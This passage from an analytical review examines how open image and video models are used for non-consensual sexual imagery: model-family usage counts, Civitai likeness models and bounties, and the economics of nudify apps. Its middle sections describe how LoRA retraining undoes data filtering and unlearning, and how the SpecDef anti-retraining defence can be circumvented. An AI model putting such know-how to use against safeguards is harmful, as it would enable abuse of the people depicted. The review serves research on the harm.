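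| Model family | Reddit: share of sexual / ordinary results (%) | Civitai and archive: share of sexual / ordinary models (%) | Safeguards reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40 / 16 | 62 / 41 | One sentence on data filtering |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46 / 24 | 8 / 9 | Licence terms |
| HunyuanVideo | 6 / 9 | 16 / 24 | Licence terms |
| LTX-Video | under 1 / 11 | 6 / 3 | None |
| SeedVR2 | 0 / 5 | under 1 / under 1 | None |
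| CogVideoX | under 1 / 8 | under 1 / under 1 | Unspecified filtering and tests, by email |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2 / 8 | 4 / 6 | Licence terms |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 5 / 10 | no count | Licence terms |
| Cosmos | under 1 / 6 | 3 / 4 | Tests for sexual content; licence terms |
| Mochi 1 | under 1 / 4 | under 1 / 14 | None |

Wan's share of the sexual results was 2.5 times its share of the ordinary ones on Reddit, and 1.5 times on Civitai and the archive. Kamachee and colleagues also counted finished videos on Civitai, where Wan had 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the ordinary ones. By that count, its lead in sexual video comes mainly from its lead in video overall. They also list HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video among the disproportionately sexual families, though each qualifies on only one of the three measures.

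The Reddit figures are the least reliable, because "Wan" and "Cosmos" are ordinary words or names, and a post complaining about a model counts as much as one showing off its results. In a separate comparison with Grok, Kamachee and colleagues give much lower Reddit ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion (1.39 and 1.04, against 2.54 and 1.90) and don't explain the difference. Wan's lead is probably still real, since Cui and colleagues, who studied fakes of real people rather than sexual material in general, traced about two-thirds of the videos to Wan.

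Of the 50 possible entries for ten developers and five kinds of safeguard, 41 are blank and five are only licence terms. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and Kamachee and colleagues read only what was available in English.

Reported safeguards also predict use poorly. Mochi 1 has almost no sexual following, although its developer reported no safeguards. Wan has the largest following on Civitai even though its developer reported filtering its data. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections prohibiting NCII. A lack of reported safeguards is not enough to draw people to a video model for sexual content. Picture quality, speed and the ability to start from a photo could all matter more, but the counts can't separate their effects.

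### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

The best evidence that a developer's choices matter comes from image models, because Stability AI released both filtered and apparently unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion. It trained the 1.x versions on web pictures with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed adult material with an automatic filter. The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, does not describe what the training data contained, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's output and popularity that the company had included sexual pictures again.

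They counted the derivatives of each version on Civitai. The last column below is worked out from their figures.

| Version | Sexual derivatives | Sexual derivatives per ordinary one | Ordinary derivatives (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images gave a similar picture, with 128 results for 2.x, at least 179,000 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

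Version 2.x had about 199 times fewer sexual derivatives than 1.x, but filtering can't be credited with the whole drop, because 2.x also had about 81 times fewer ordinary derivatives. People had largely stopped building on it. At the 1.x ratio of sexual to ordinary derivatives, its 930 ordinary derivatives would have come with about 456 sexual ones, but it had only 186. Sexual derivatives therefore fell by about 60% relative to ordinary ones, and the general loss of interest accounts for the rest of the drop.

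The filter certainly caused some of that loss of interest. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual content, and another complained that it was also poor for celebrities and artists. But the new version also used a different text encoder (the part that interprets the prompt), so anyone who switched generally had to give up a large collection of LoRAs made for 1.x. On these figures, filtering could have cut the number of sexual derivatives by a factor of between about 2.5 and about 199. Kamachee and colleagues claim only a strong association and mention changes in architecture and community preferences as other possible causes.

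The comparison is also hard to read as a fall in abuse, because people who disliked 2.x still had 1.x on their computers. The figure of 186 shows that they did not use the filtered model for sexual content, but not that they made less of it.

Wan became the leading base for sexual video even though Alibaba reports having filtered its training data. The technical report, *Wan* (2025), says that an internal safety model scored all the data for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and that the team removed inappropriate material based on those scores. The report doesn't give the score threshold or the amount removed.

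Alibaba's filter for Wan may have been weak, or it may have worked and hobbyists then added back what was missing, which Cui and colleagues say is possible. They had more reason to do so than users of Stable Diffusion 2.x did, because Wan was by far the most popular open video model on Civitai, while 2.x had to compete with a familiar unfiltered predecessor. If that is right, filtering drives people away mainly when they can return to a comparable model, which is also when it does least to reduce the total number of people who misuse AI. Two cases are too few to establish this, and Wan isn't a clean test without details of Alibaba's filter.

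### What filtering can and cannot remove

Experiments show more clearly what is technically possible. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a measure that child-safety organisations recommend: removing pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual material. Removing only illegal images is not enough, because a model can combine two things it has seen separately. For ethical and legal reasons, the team used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered pictures.

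In an initial comparison of more than 20 automatic detectors, the best found 94% of the pictures of children, which would still leave millions in a collection of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children, so a developer who used it would throw away a lot of harmless material.

They measured the remaining protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

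1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With the filtered models, users needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which corresponds to a success rate per attempt, *r*, of at least 22%. This is a small nuisance for someone who can make a picture in seconds. After a short round of LoRA training, the filtered models took the same number of attempts as the unfiltered ones or one more.

To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues chose a subject the model could not have seen: Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt made the base model produce it. After LoRA training on 200 pictures, 87 images out of 100 showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The derivative had added an entire concept, which the base model could combine with concepts from its original training.

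Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. A determined person may well be able to undo the filtering in an open model, but it is less clear how much effort that would take. A cartoon character looks much the same in every picture, while realistic sexual content involves many bodies, positions and camera angles, so restoring it to a thoroughly filtered model could take far more pictures and training. Kamachee and colleagues cite the same experiments and still recommend filtering because of that extra effort.

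The experiments also showed that filtering affected the content a model could produce, but filtered and unfiltered models were about equally good at learning what a particular person looked like. Removing every sexual picture from the training data therefore does not stop people from adding faces.

Results from language models are somewhat more encouraging. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained that study's filtered model on dangerous biology and compared it with others. At the fastest training speed they tried, an ordinary model reached 60% on the exam questions after about 10 steps and the filtered one after about 126. At a third of that speed, the filtered model had not reached 60% after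 510 steps. The comparison is rough because the models had different starting points, but it suggests that filtering makes retraining several times slower. That delay matters to an amateur, but much less to somebody who can leave a computer running overnight.

### Making a model hard to retrain

Early methods of unlearning, or suppressing an ability after training, were fragile. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless pictures could bring back concepts that developers had removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

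Rosati and colleagues came close to the ideal test of what a derivative adds. They used 205 prompts that always produced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A standard unlearning method reduced the number of images containing nudity to 32 (16%). They then trained a LoRA on the weakened model, and the number rose to about 119 (58%). This derivative more than tripled the success rate, which is a clear capability effect, but it restored only part of an ability the developer had removed.

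Newer methods aim to make that second step fail. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternated between two kinds of training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One preserved the model's handling of harmless pictures, and the other scrambled its internal representation of the unwanted ones. The model then produced noise or failed pictures at every point the team checked when they tried to retrain it on sexual images. It could still learn harmless subjects, which an earlier method of resisting retraining had largely prevented.

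However, the retraining lasted only 2,500 steps. Creţu and colleagues trained a LoRA for 5,000 steps in 16 minutes, though with different settings. Abdalla and colleagues also retrained on only about 20 pictures, protected against one concept at a time, and say the method does not guarantee immunity. In their test with Van Gogh's style, the protection began to fail after about 600 steps, although the model then mostly copied its training pictures instead of applying the style to new subjects.

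Rosati and colleagues tried a more drastic method called SpecDef. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its error. The more sharply the error curves as the weights change, the smaller the steps have to be. If the curvature is *L*, steps much larger than 1/*L* overshoot and increase the error. SpecDef multiplies some of the numbers that control the curvature by a large factor, such as 10,000, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model makes the same pictures as before, but training it with steps of the usual size ruins it. After attempted retraining, none of the images in the 205-prompt test contained nudity.

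The same paper also proves that this defence can't be complete. Someone who understands it can spread the enlarged numbers over extra layers. If the largest number is *M*, making the model *k* times deeper reduces it to the *k*th root of *M*. If *M* is 10,000 and *k* is 4, the largest number falls to 10, but the model becomes about four times as large. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues say that no known method definitively prevents people from retraining open weights.

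Progress in protecting models against retraining continues, mostly on language models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) scored unlearning as one minus the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. After retraining on 60 samples, a standard method's score fell to 0.37, while a version with the new protection scored 0.64. This is a clear improvement, but a community of hobbyists could collect far more than 60 samples.

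All these defences against retraining would stop more amateurs than experts, but an expert who gets past them can upload the unlocked model for everyone else to use. How much the defences reduce abuse therefore depends partly on whether model hubs accept such files.

### One photo instead of twenty

While researchers were trying to make derivatives harder to produce, likeness LoRAs were becoming less necessary. A likeness LoRA requires a set of pictures (about 20 can be enough) and a round of training for each new person. An image-to-video model such as Wan can instead take a single photo when the user runs it. The model uses the photo as a reference frame and generates frames that continue from it as the written prompt describes. The face, hair and clothes come from the photo, so nobody has to train the model on that person first.

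DeepNude also worked from one photo, but it could only alter that photo. Wan is a general model that can show the person moving in a situation that never occurred.

The 4chan data fit this account. Hobbyists have made many celebrity LoRAs for SDXL, and its share of the celebrity images was twice its share of the images of other people. Wan's share of the videos differed much less between the two groups. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to image-to-video generation, which works equally well without a LoRA of the person. They used automatic tools to identify both the models and the celebrities, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the gap for images is large.

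LoRAs of individuals still have some advantages. A LoRA trained on many pictures should preserve a person's likeness better when they turn round, because a model working from one photo has to invent the sides it doesn't show. Video also needs more graphics memory, which Cui and colleagues put at 24 gigabytes for Wan 2.1 and 8 for SDXL, and most of the clips they found lasted between five and eight seconds. That gap may narrow. 4chan users shared a general guide to Wan that was largely about speed and claimed to cut the time per clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to 5.

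General models can therefore increasingly do what likeness derivatives do, especially for video, but they have not replaced content derivatives to the same extent. When a developer has filtered out sexual material, someone still has to add it back. Kamachee and colleagues report that Civitai hosts thousands of LoRAs that make video models more consistent, more dynamic or more specialised in sexual content. Users need neither kind of derivative when a general model lacks effective safeguards, as the misuse of Grok showed.

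Each likeness LoRA in Cui and colleagues' collection, which covered 492 famous women, could be used against one woman, whereas a LoRA that adds a sexual act to an image-to-video model can be used against anyone whose photo the user has. The number of derivatives on a hub could therefore fall while the number of possible victims rose. A ban on models of real people, such as Civitai's, would still protect celebrities from existing likeness LoRAs, but it would do little for private people whose likeness nobody has ever modeled.

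## Model hubs: who builds, downloads and pays

A model hub usually shows each file's name, uploader, tags, date and number of downloads. Researchers have used these public pages to count tens of thousands of models of real people. The pages are a good source on who supplies the models but a much poorer one on who uses them.

Most of this research concerns Civitai. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. Most of the counts in this research predate May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people.

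### A few thousand suppliers

Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from its launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. The models came from 2,804 accounts and had 14,908,183 downloads in total. An initial check suggested that nearly all of them were meant for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

One account had posted 975 models, while 1,397 accounts, almost exactly half, had posted one each. These single-upload accounts supplied about 4% of the models, and the others averaged 23 each. Training 23 models of famous women looks more like a hobby than an attack on one particular woman, but a single upload could be either.

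Because uploaders choose their own tags, Hawkins and colleagues also examined a smaller group of models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those that hardly anyone used, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person. Of these, 96% depicted women, and nine in ten were on Civitai.

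Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found nearly the same total using a different label, Civitai's "person of interest" flag. In January 2025 the flag was on 33,804 of the 221,304 add-on files they collected. They extracted names from the flagged files' filenames and used three language models to identify the people depicted. They kept a name only if at least two models returned the same person and country and all three returned the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

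The method recognises only people with a public record, so it would miss a model of somebody's neighbour, though Hawkins and colleagues did find a "celebrity" with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Pictures of such people are easy to get. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 16 models of online content creators that, according to their descriptions, were trained on pictures from the creators' own social-media accounts.

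Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs, with data up to May 2026, for image models advertised for purposes that the hubs' own rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 models from 7,372 developers, only 14 of whom had more than 100 models each. They counted new versions and copies on other hubs separately, so the number of distinct models is lower. About three-quarters of the models were sexual. Only 935 models depicted real people, presumably in part because Civitai had banned such models by then.

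They also compared the harmfulness of pictures from specialised and base models. They ran 34 harmful prompts through 170 specialised models and 18 base models, and had another AI model score each picture's harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts in its own speciality, the average specialised model scored 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the base models. The gain is modest, but the test covered harms ranging from gore to copyright infringement and did not measure whether a picture resembled a particular person, which is the main thing a likeness model adds.

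The small number of suppliers does not show that the problem is limited to a small group of committed abusers. If 500 people download a model that one person uploaded, they may all have traded fakes for years or may never have had one, and the uploader's record would look the same in both cases.

Uploaders are also only some of the people who build models. Civitai lets users train LoRAs on rented computers, so they don't need their own graphics processor. On a marketing page, the cloud-computing company RunPod quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that the hub had trained 868,069 LoRAs on RunPod's machines in one month. That is nearly four times the total number of add-on files Wagner and Cetinic found on the hub after more than two years. Many of the LoRAs trained that month were probably failed attempts or successive versions, and there is no published breakdown by subject. Even so, most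 training evidently never leads to a public upload. A man who trains a model of his colleague has good reason to keep it private, so the published counts likely leave out builders who target private people.

### The rise after Flux

Black Forest Labs, a German company, released Flux in August 2024. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month. By December there were almost 2,400 a month, compared with an average of about 1,300 since the hub's launch. Hawkins and colleagues labelled a sample by hand and found that 44% of its Flux LoRAs uploaded in December depicted real people. They attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper customisation, and think Flux made such models accessible to more people.

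The timing supports a link with Flux, but uploads could have risen without more people uploading. A LoRA made for Stable Diffusion does not work with Flux, so someone with 50 celebrity models for the old base had to train 50 new ones to get the better quality. In that case, the same people would be producing more convincing likenesses, which is a capability effect. A monthly count of first-time uploaders would help distinguish this from growth in the number of uploaders, but Hawkins and colleagues do not give one.

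They also report that 35% of the Flux LoRAs in their Civitai sample depicted real people, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample included only models with the base model's name in the title, and many uploaders used just the celebrity's name and the word "LoRA". The 799 Stable Diffusion models of real people in the sample are a small fraction of the 34,439 that had the "Celebrity" tag.

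Downloaders responded quickly too. The Flux models of real people in the sample had about 722,000 Civitai downloads by the end of 2024, after less than five months. The Stable Diffusion ones had about 759,000, some of them going back two years. Again, these figures don't show whether the downloads came from new users or from existing users replacing their collections.

### Why build for almost nothing?

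Civitai users can tip one another in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had received almost 1.5 million Buzz, or about $1,500. That is about 4 cents per model, 53 cents per uploader, or a cent for every hundred downloads.

Builders earned slightly less in tips from models of real people than from other models. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers 87,042 models, with data up to December 2023, when the hub was about a year old. The average model of a real person had received about 7 Buzz in tips, less than a cent, while other models averaged 45. Models that Civitai labelled as sexually explicit averaged 70.

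Some builders make money outside the hubs. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 links to outside sites and contacts in the descriptions of harmful models, and 43% led to paid-access sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi. One developer who sold LoRAs and pictures and offered to train models to order had more than 3,000 recorded payments. The largest group of connected models, 668 in all, advertised a commission service with a price list of 649 characters and styles and a record of 914 completed orders. However, that service dealt mainly in pornography and characters from films, games and comics. There are no comparable figures for models of real people, so it is unclear whether their builders earn more than the tips suggest.

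Status is a more likely motive for many of these creators. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which Wagner and Cetinic regard as an incentive to make such models. Wei and colleagues mapped who followed whom on the hub. They found that people who had shared at least three models of real people tended to have more followers, and better-connected ones, than people who had shared neither such models nor explicit ones. This doesn't prove that these models attracted the followers, since anyone who uploads often is likely to gain some.

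Other builders may want the model for themselves. Sharing a trained model takes a few more minutes, which could explain why half the uploaders posted only one. Collectors also want to keep the files available. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that hundreds of people belonged to the chat channel where volunteers coordinated copying banned models to Hugging Face.

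These are inferences from public behaviour, because none of the studies interviewed builders. The pay is low, but when a likeness takes only 20 photos and 15 minutes to train, a place on a leaderboard or a few grateful comments may be enough reward. Easier training can therefore bring in suppliers who would never have done the work when it was harder, whether or not it also brings in new users.

### Paying someone else to train it

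Civitai also let people offer a reward to someone who would train a model for them. A customer posted a description, example pictures and an offer of Buzz, other users submitted entries, and the customer chose one or more winners. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests, called bounties, posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Customers had awarded the Buzz for 84% of them. About 62% of the requests were for LoRAs, so most customers wanted a tool they could use repeatedly, not just a picture.

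Ghosh and colleagues identified explicit requests using Civitai's ratings of the example pictures, supplemented by the text of the request. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to find requests for real people, and a team member checked every case it flagged. This confirmed 323 requests for real people. Of these, 289 were for women and only 24 were explicit.

The figure of 24 probably understates the sexual use. A customer can submit ordinary photos with a request, receive a LoRA of the woman's face, and then combine it at home with a model made for pornography. Some of the other 299 requests may have been only for fan art, but it's impossible to tell how many from their wording. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, though some continued to appear.

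Most of the people whose jobs Ghosh and colleagues could establish were actors, but the system worked for anyone whose photos the customer had. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a private person with no significant public presence online. In four other cases, customers claimed that the pictures showed themselves or their spouses. One customer didn't say that the pictures were of his wife until other users had questioned the request, and nobody could verify his claim.

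Customers paid an average of $6.00 for explicit requests of all kinds and $5.30 for the rest, about $27,000 in total. Both averages are lower bounds, since comments under the requests suggest that some customers also paid people privately. Ghosh and colleagues give no separate average for requests involving real people. If those requests cost about the same as the others, a customer could get a custom model of a particular woman for a few dollars, without owning suitable hardware or learning how to train a model.

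This is a clear example of a participation effect, because the service removed the obstacle that would have stopped an unskilled customer. But it received 323 requests in more than 15 months, far fewer than the number of free downloads.

### How concentrated were the customers?

Ghosh and colleagues measured how unevenly the requests were spread among customers with the Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes. It compares the number of requests made by every possible pair of customers:

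G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of requests that customer i posted, and n is the number of customers. If all customers posted the same number, every difference is zero, so G is 0. If one customer in a very large group posted every request, G is close to 1.

Suppose that four customers post one request each and a fifth posts six. The fifth differs from each of the others by five, and the formula counts every pair twice, so the differences add up to 2 × 4 × 5 = 40. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 gives a G of 0.4. In this example, the busiest 20% of customers (one person) posted 60% of the requests, and the real figures are similar.

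| Type of request | Gini coefficient | Share posted by the busiest 20% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.45 | 56% |
| Not explicit | 0.41 | 53% |
| Explicit | 0.37 | 49% |

The first row overlaps with the other two because each request for a real person was also counted as either explicit or non-explicit. Requests for real people were slightly more concentrated, but there were so few that a few very active customers could explain the difference.

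These figures also set an upper limit on the number of customers. If the busiest fifth posted 56% of the 323 requests for real people, or about 181, the other four-fifths posted about 142. Each customer posted at least one request, so the other four-fifths were at most about 142 people, which puts the total at no more than about 178. The busiest fifth was then at most about 36 accounts, averaging at least five requests each.

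A customer who orders five or more likenesses is a regular, and paid requests mostly increase what such a person can do. Those who ordered only one are more likely to be newcomers, though they may have had other accounts or made fakes in other ways before. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the customers were during those 15 months, so it doesn't show what any of them did earlier. The figures from Hawkins and colleagues imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.47 for uploaders of "Celebrity" models, but this doesn't show whether the uploaders were new to making fakes either.

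### From downloads to people

None of the studies reports how many models the average downloader took, so we can't tell how many people were behind the 14.9 million downloads, the figure most likely to suggest a mass of new abusers. If the average was five, there were about 3 million downloaders, as many as Civitai had registered users. If it was 100, there were about 149,000, and if it was 1,000, there were about 15,000.

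Some people download in bulk. Wang and colleagues found two collections on Hugging Face that contained the same 9,982 model files, which nobody would have picked out one by one. People also download new versions of models they already have. But Civitai's download counts miss anyone who gets a copy elsewhere, and some users never need to download a model. Wang and colleagues also found that two companies offered 3,930 of the harmful models as online services. The companies do not disclose how often people use these models.

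Downloads were spread across many models. Based on Hawkins and colleagues' figures, the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models had about 1.4 million downloads, just under 10% of the total, and the rest averaged nearly 400 each. This could mean that many people each wanted a model of someone different, or that a smaller number each downloaded models of many women.

Labels are a poor guide to what people did with the models they downloaded. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but fewer than 0.4% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed the models themselves, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. People also didn't need an explicit model to make explicit pictures. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the explicit images on Civitai came from models without the hub's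 explicit label.

They also found that models of real people made up 15.5% of all models but had produced only 5.5% of the images that users posted on the site, an average of 11 per model against 28 for the others. The gap seems to reflect fewer downloads. Models of real people averaged 582 downloads and the others 1,539, so users posted roughly one image for every 53 downloads in the first group and every 55 in the second. The lower image count is therefore weak evidence that people seldom used the models they downloaded or kept more of the results private. However, it is unknown how many images people kept on their own computers, and they had most reason to do so with explicit pictures of real people.

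Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of Civitai's images rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This increase doesn't show whether more people misused AI. Most of the hub's models are for fictional characters, styles and other subjects, so this is not mainly a trend in abuse. The share could also have risen because different people joined, existing users changed what they made, or people interested in other things left.

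Records for individual accounts would be more useful. A rise in the number of accounts whose first download was a model of a real person would suggest that new people were arriving, while a rise in downloads by long-standing accounts would suggest that existing users were doing more. Civitai may hold such records, but these studies relied on what the hubs make public. Even account records wouldn't show whether the owner of a new account was new to making fakes, since that person may have made them in Photoshop for years.

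## Nudify apps as businesses

Operators of nudify apps sell directly to the people who make the images, so their prices, free offers and advertising show which customers they want. Analytics companies also estimate how many people visit their sites. This evidence differs from download counts on a model hub, which can't show whether the downloaders are new to making fakes.

Operators can save a lot of money by starting from an open base model, which is usually free to copy. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the 20 sites it examined referred to open-source models as their foundation. Apps can also use closed models. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (Tech Transparency Project, April 2026) describes a chat app that undressed the person in a test photo by passing the photo to Grok, a closed model.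 The app's developer said he had not known Grok could produce such images and had since tightened the settings.

### What customers get for their money

In July 2024, Gibson and colleagues went through the 20 sites in their study as a new customer would and recorded every feature, price and payment option. They uploaded no photos, so their findings cover what the sites advertised, not how well the tools worked. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women. Eighteen did it automatically, one swapped faces, and one passed the photo to a human "expert" with AI tools for $20 an image. Nine could also place the person in a sexual scene.

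On the cheapest paid plans of the 19 automated sites, an image cost $0.31 on average, ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. Eight sites charged more for extra features, seven sold credits at a discount to bigger spenders, and four had a single subscription, which averaged $16 a month. Prices were similar two years later. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harms, found typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per image, bundles of credits from $9.99, and subscriptions from $9.99 a month.

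Fourteen of the 20 sites offered free features, and eight of those undressed photos for free but blurred the result or added a large watermark. Free offers were even more common in a later study by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, which is summarised in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025). Williams started with 101 apps and dropped those that were defunct, duplicated, in Russian or mainly for something else. For ethical and legal reasons, she also dropped apps that did not require users and subjects to be adults, so her sample leaves out some of the most careless operators. Of the 29 apps left, 26 had a free trial or free tier, and six sold single images or small bundles.

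A free sample removes the risk of paying for a scam, which matters most to someone who has never used such a tool. Other features suit people who already make a lot of images. Ten of the sites in Gibson and colleagues' audit sold a place nearer the front of the queue, and eight sold faster processing. The same business can therefore have a participation effect through its free tier and a capability effect through its expensive tiers.

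Payment is the step where a casual customer is most likely to give up. Seventeen of the 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Only eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. Four sites offered discounts of 10 to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that many customers prefer to pay another way.

Operators have since found ways to make cryptocurrency less of an obstacle. Some of the 28 sites that ISD examined closely had a "pay by card" button that settled the payment in cryptocurrency behind the scenes. At least four took Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site recruited "dealers" to accept ordinary person-to-person payments on its behalf and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. A committed abuser could learn to use cryptocurrency in an afternoon, so these arrangements are probably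 meant to keep customers who wouldn't bother.

### Paying for new customers

Eight of the 20 sites in the 2024 audit ran affiliate schemes, in which the operator pays an outside promoter a share of the revenue from anyone who signs up through the promoter's link. Six disclosed the share, which ranged from 25% to 50%. ISD found one site that claimed to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%. If the claim is true, affiliates brought that site at least $6.5 million in sales.

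Ordinary users can also recruit others. Five of the sites gave a user two or three free images for each new person who signed up. Williams found discounts or credits for recruitment in about two-thirds of her apps, and argues that they encourage people who make NCII to introduce others to the practice. Heavy users have the strongest reason to bring in beginners, because they are the ones who run out of credits and want more. But operators reward users for each new account, and its owner may have already used a competing app.

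Some operators also sell to would-be competitors. Five of the 20 sites offered access to their model through a programming interface, for between $20 and $299 a month, so that other businesses could sell the service under their own names. The $299 tier included a manager and a marketing plan. At the average price of $0.31 an image, a reseller would need to sell about 965 images a month to cover that fee. Because resellers don't need their own model or graphics processor, people with no technical skill can become suppliers as well as users.

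Resale and duplicate sites also make the market look more crowded than it is. Among the 28 sites that ISD studied closely, shared icons linked web addresses into at least 12 groups, each apparently run by a single operator. One operator ran two similarly named sites and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at a different gender or sexual orientation. A spare site also keeps the business going if the main one disappears.

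### What a casual user is worth

Suppose an operator gives every newcomer *f* free images. A share *s* of newcomers then buy one bundle at price *P*, an affiliate takes a fraction *a* of that price, and the buyer makes *n* more images. If each image costs the operator *c* to produce, the average gain per newcomer is

*s* × [*P*(1 − *a*) − *nc*] − *fc*

Most of the numbers come from ISD. The cheapest bundle costs $9.99, an affiliate may take 40%, and two free images is within the usual range of one to five. At $0.31 each, $9.99 buys about 32 images. There is no good published figure for *c*, but one site charged only $0.06 an image in 2024 and presumably was not selling at a loss, so $0.06 is a cautious guess.

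With these numbers, the affiliate receives $4.00 and the paid images cost $1.92 to make, which leaves the operator $4.07 per buyer. The free images cost $0.12 per newcomer, so the operator breaks even if about one newcomer in 34 buys a single bundle. If an image costs only one cent to make, the operator breaks even at about one buyer in 280 newcomers.

If 1,000 people try the app, 50 of them buy one bundle and none returns, the operator makes about $84 at the higher production cost and $264 at the lower one. These figures leave out payment fees, staff and fixed costs such as web hosting, but those grow slowly, if at all, with each extra beginner. An operator can therefore make money from people who use the app for one evening, and has good reason to seek them out.

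Each regular user is still worth more. Someone who keeps a $9.99 subscription for a year pays about $120, as much as 12 people who each buy one bundle. The operator gains both from recruiting beginners and from turning them into regulars, and the prices alone don't show which earns more.

### How many people visit

Murphy (2023) reported Graphika's estimate that 24 million people visited the undressing sites of 34 providers in September 2023. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) gives a July 2025 estimate by the online publication Indicator that 85 sites had 18.5 million visitors a month and up to $36 million a year in revenue. Indicator's investigators reviewed each site by hand to see how it made money and combined this with data from several outside platforms. They believed theirs was the first estimate of the industry's revenue.

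Spread over 12 months, $36 million is $3 million a month, or about 16 cents per visitor. If every buyer had paid $9.99, that would be about 300,000 purchases a month, or one for every 62 visitors. This estimate is rough because some people buy single images and others pay for larger plans, but it fits a business in which only a small minority of visitors pay.

ISD's count is more recent and wider. ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked by hand that each site could make sexual images from photos of real people. It found 181 sites, which together had about 40.1 million visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The busiest had more than 9 million. The traffic figures come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from samples and had no data for 21 of the sites. Anyone who visited three sites would count three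 times in the total.

These counts can't show how fast the industry has grown, because each covers a different list of sites. Indicator tracked the same ten leading sites and found that they had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. Yet one of the best-known services had more than doubled its monthly traffic compared with the first half of the year. If that service was among the ten, the others together probably lost visits, which would be consistent with users switching sites as well as with new people arriving.

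### What direct visits imply

ISD also broke down the traffic of the ten busiest sites, which had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 | 52.4% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 | 2.7% |

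A direct visit has no recorded source, often because the person typed the address or used a bookmark, and so already knew the site. The high share of direct visits therefore suggests that many visits come from returning users. The ten sites also had about 54 million visits a month, while all the sites with data had 40.1 million monthly visitors, so the average visitor to the top ten came at least 1.3 times a month. Indicator reports that the most popular services appear to have a reliable stream of repeat customers.

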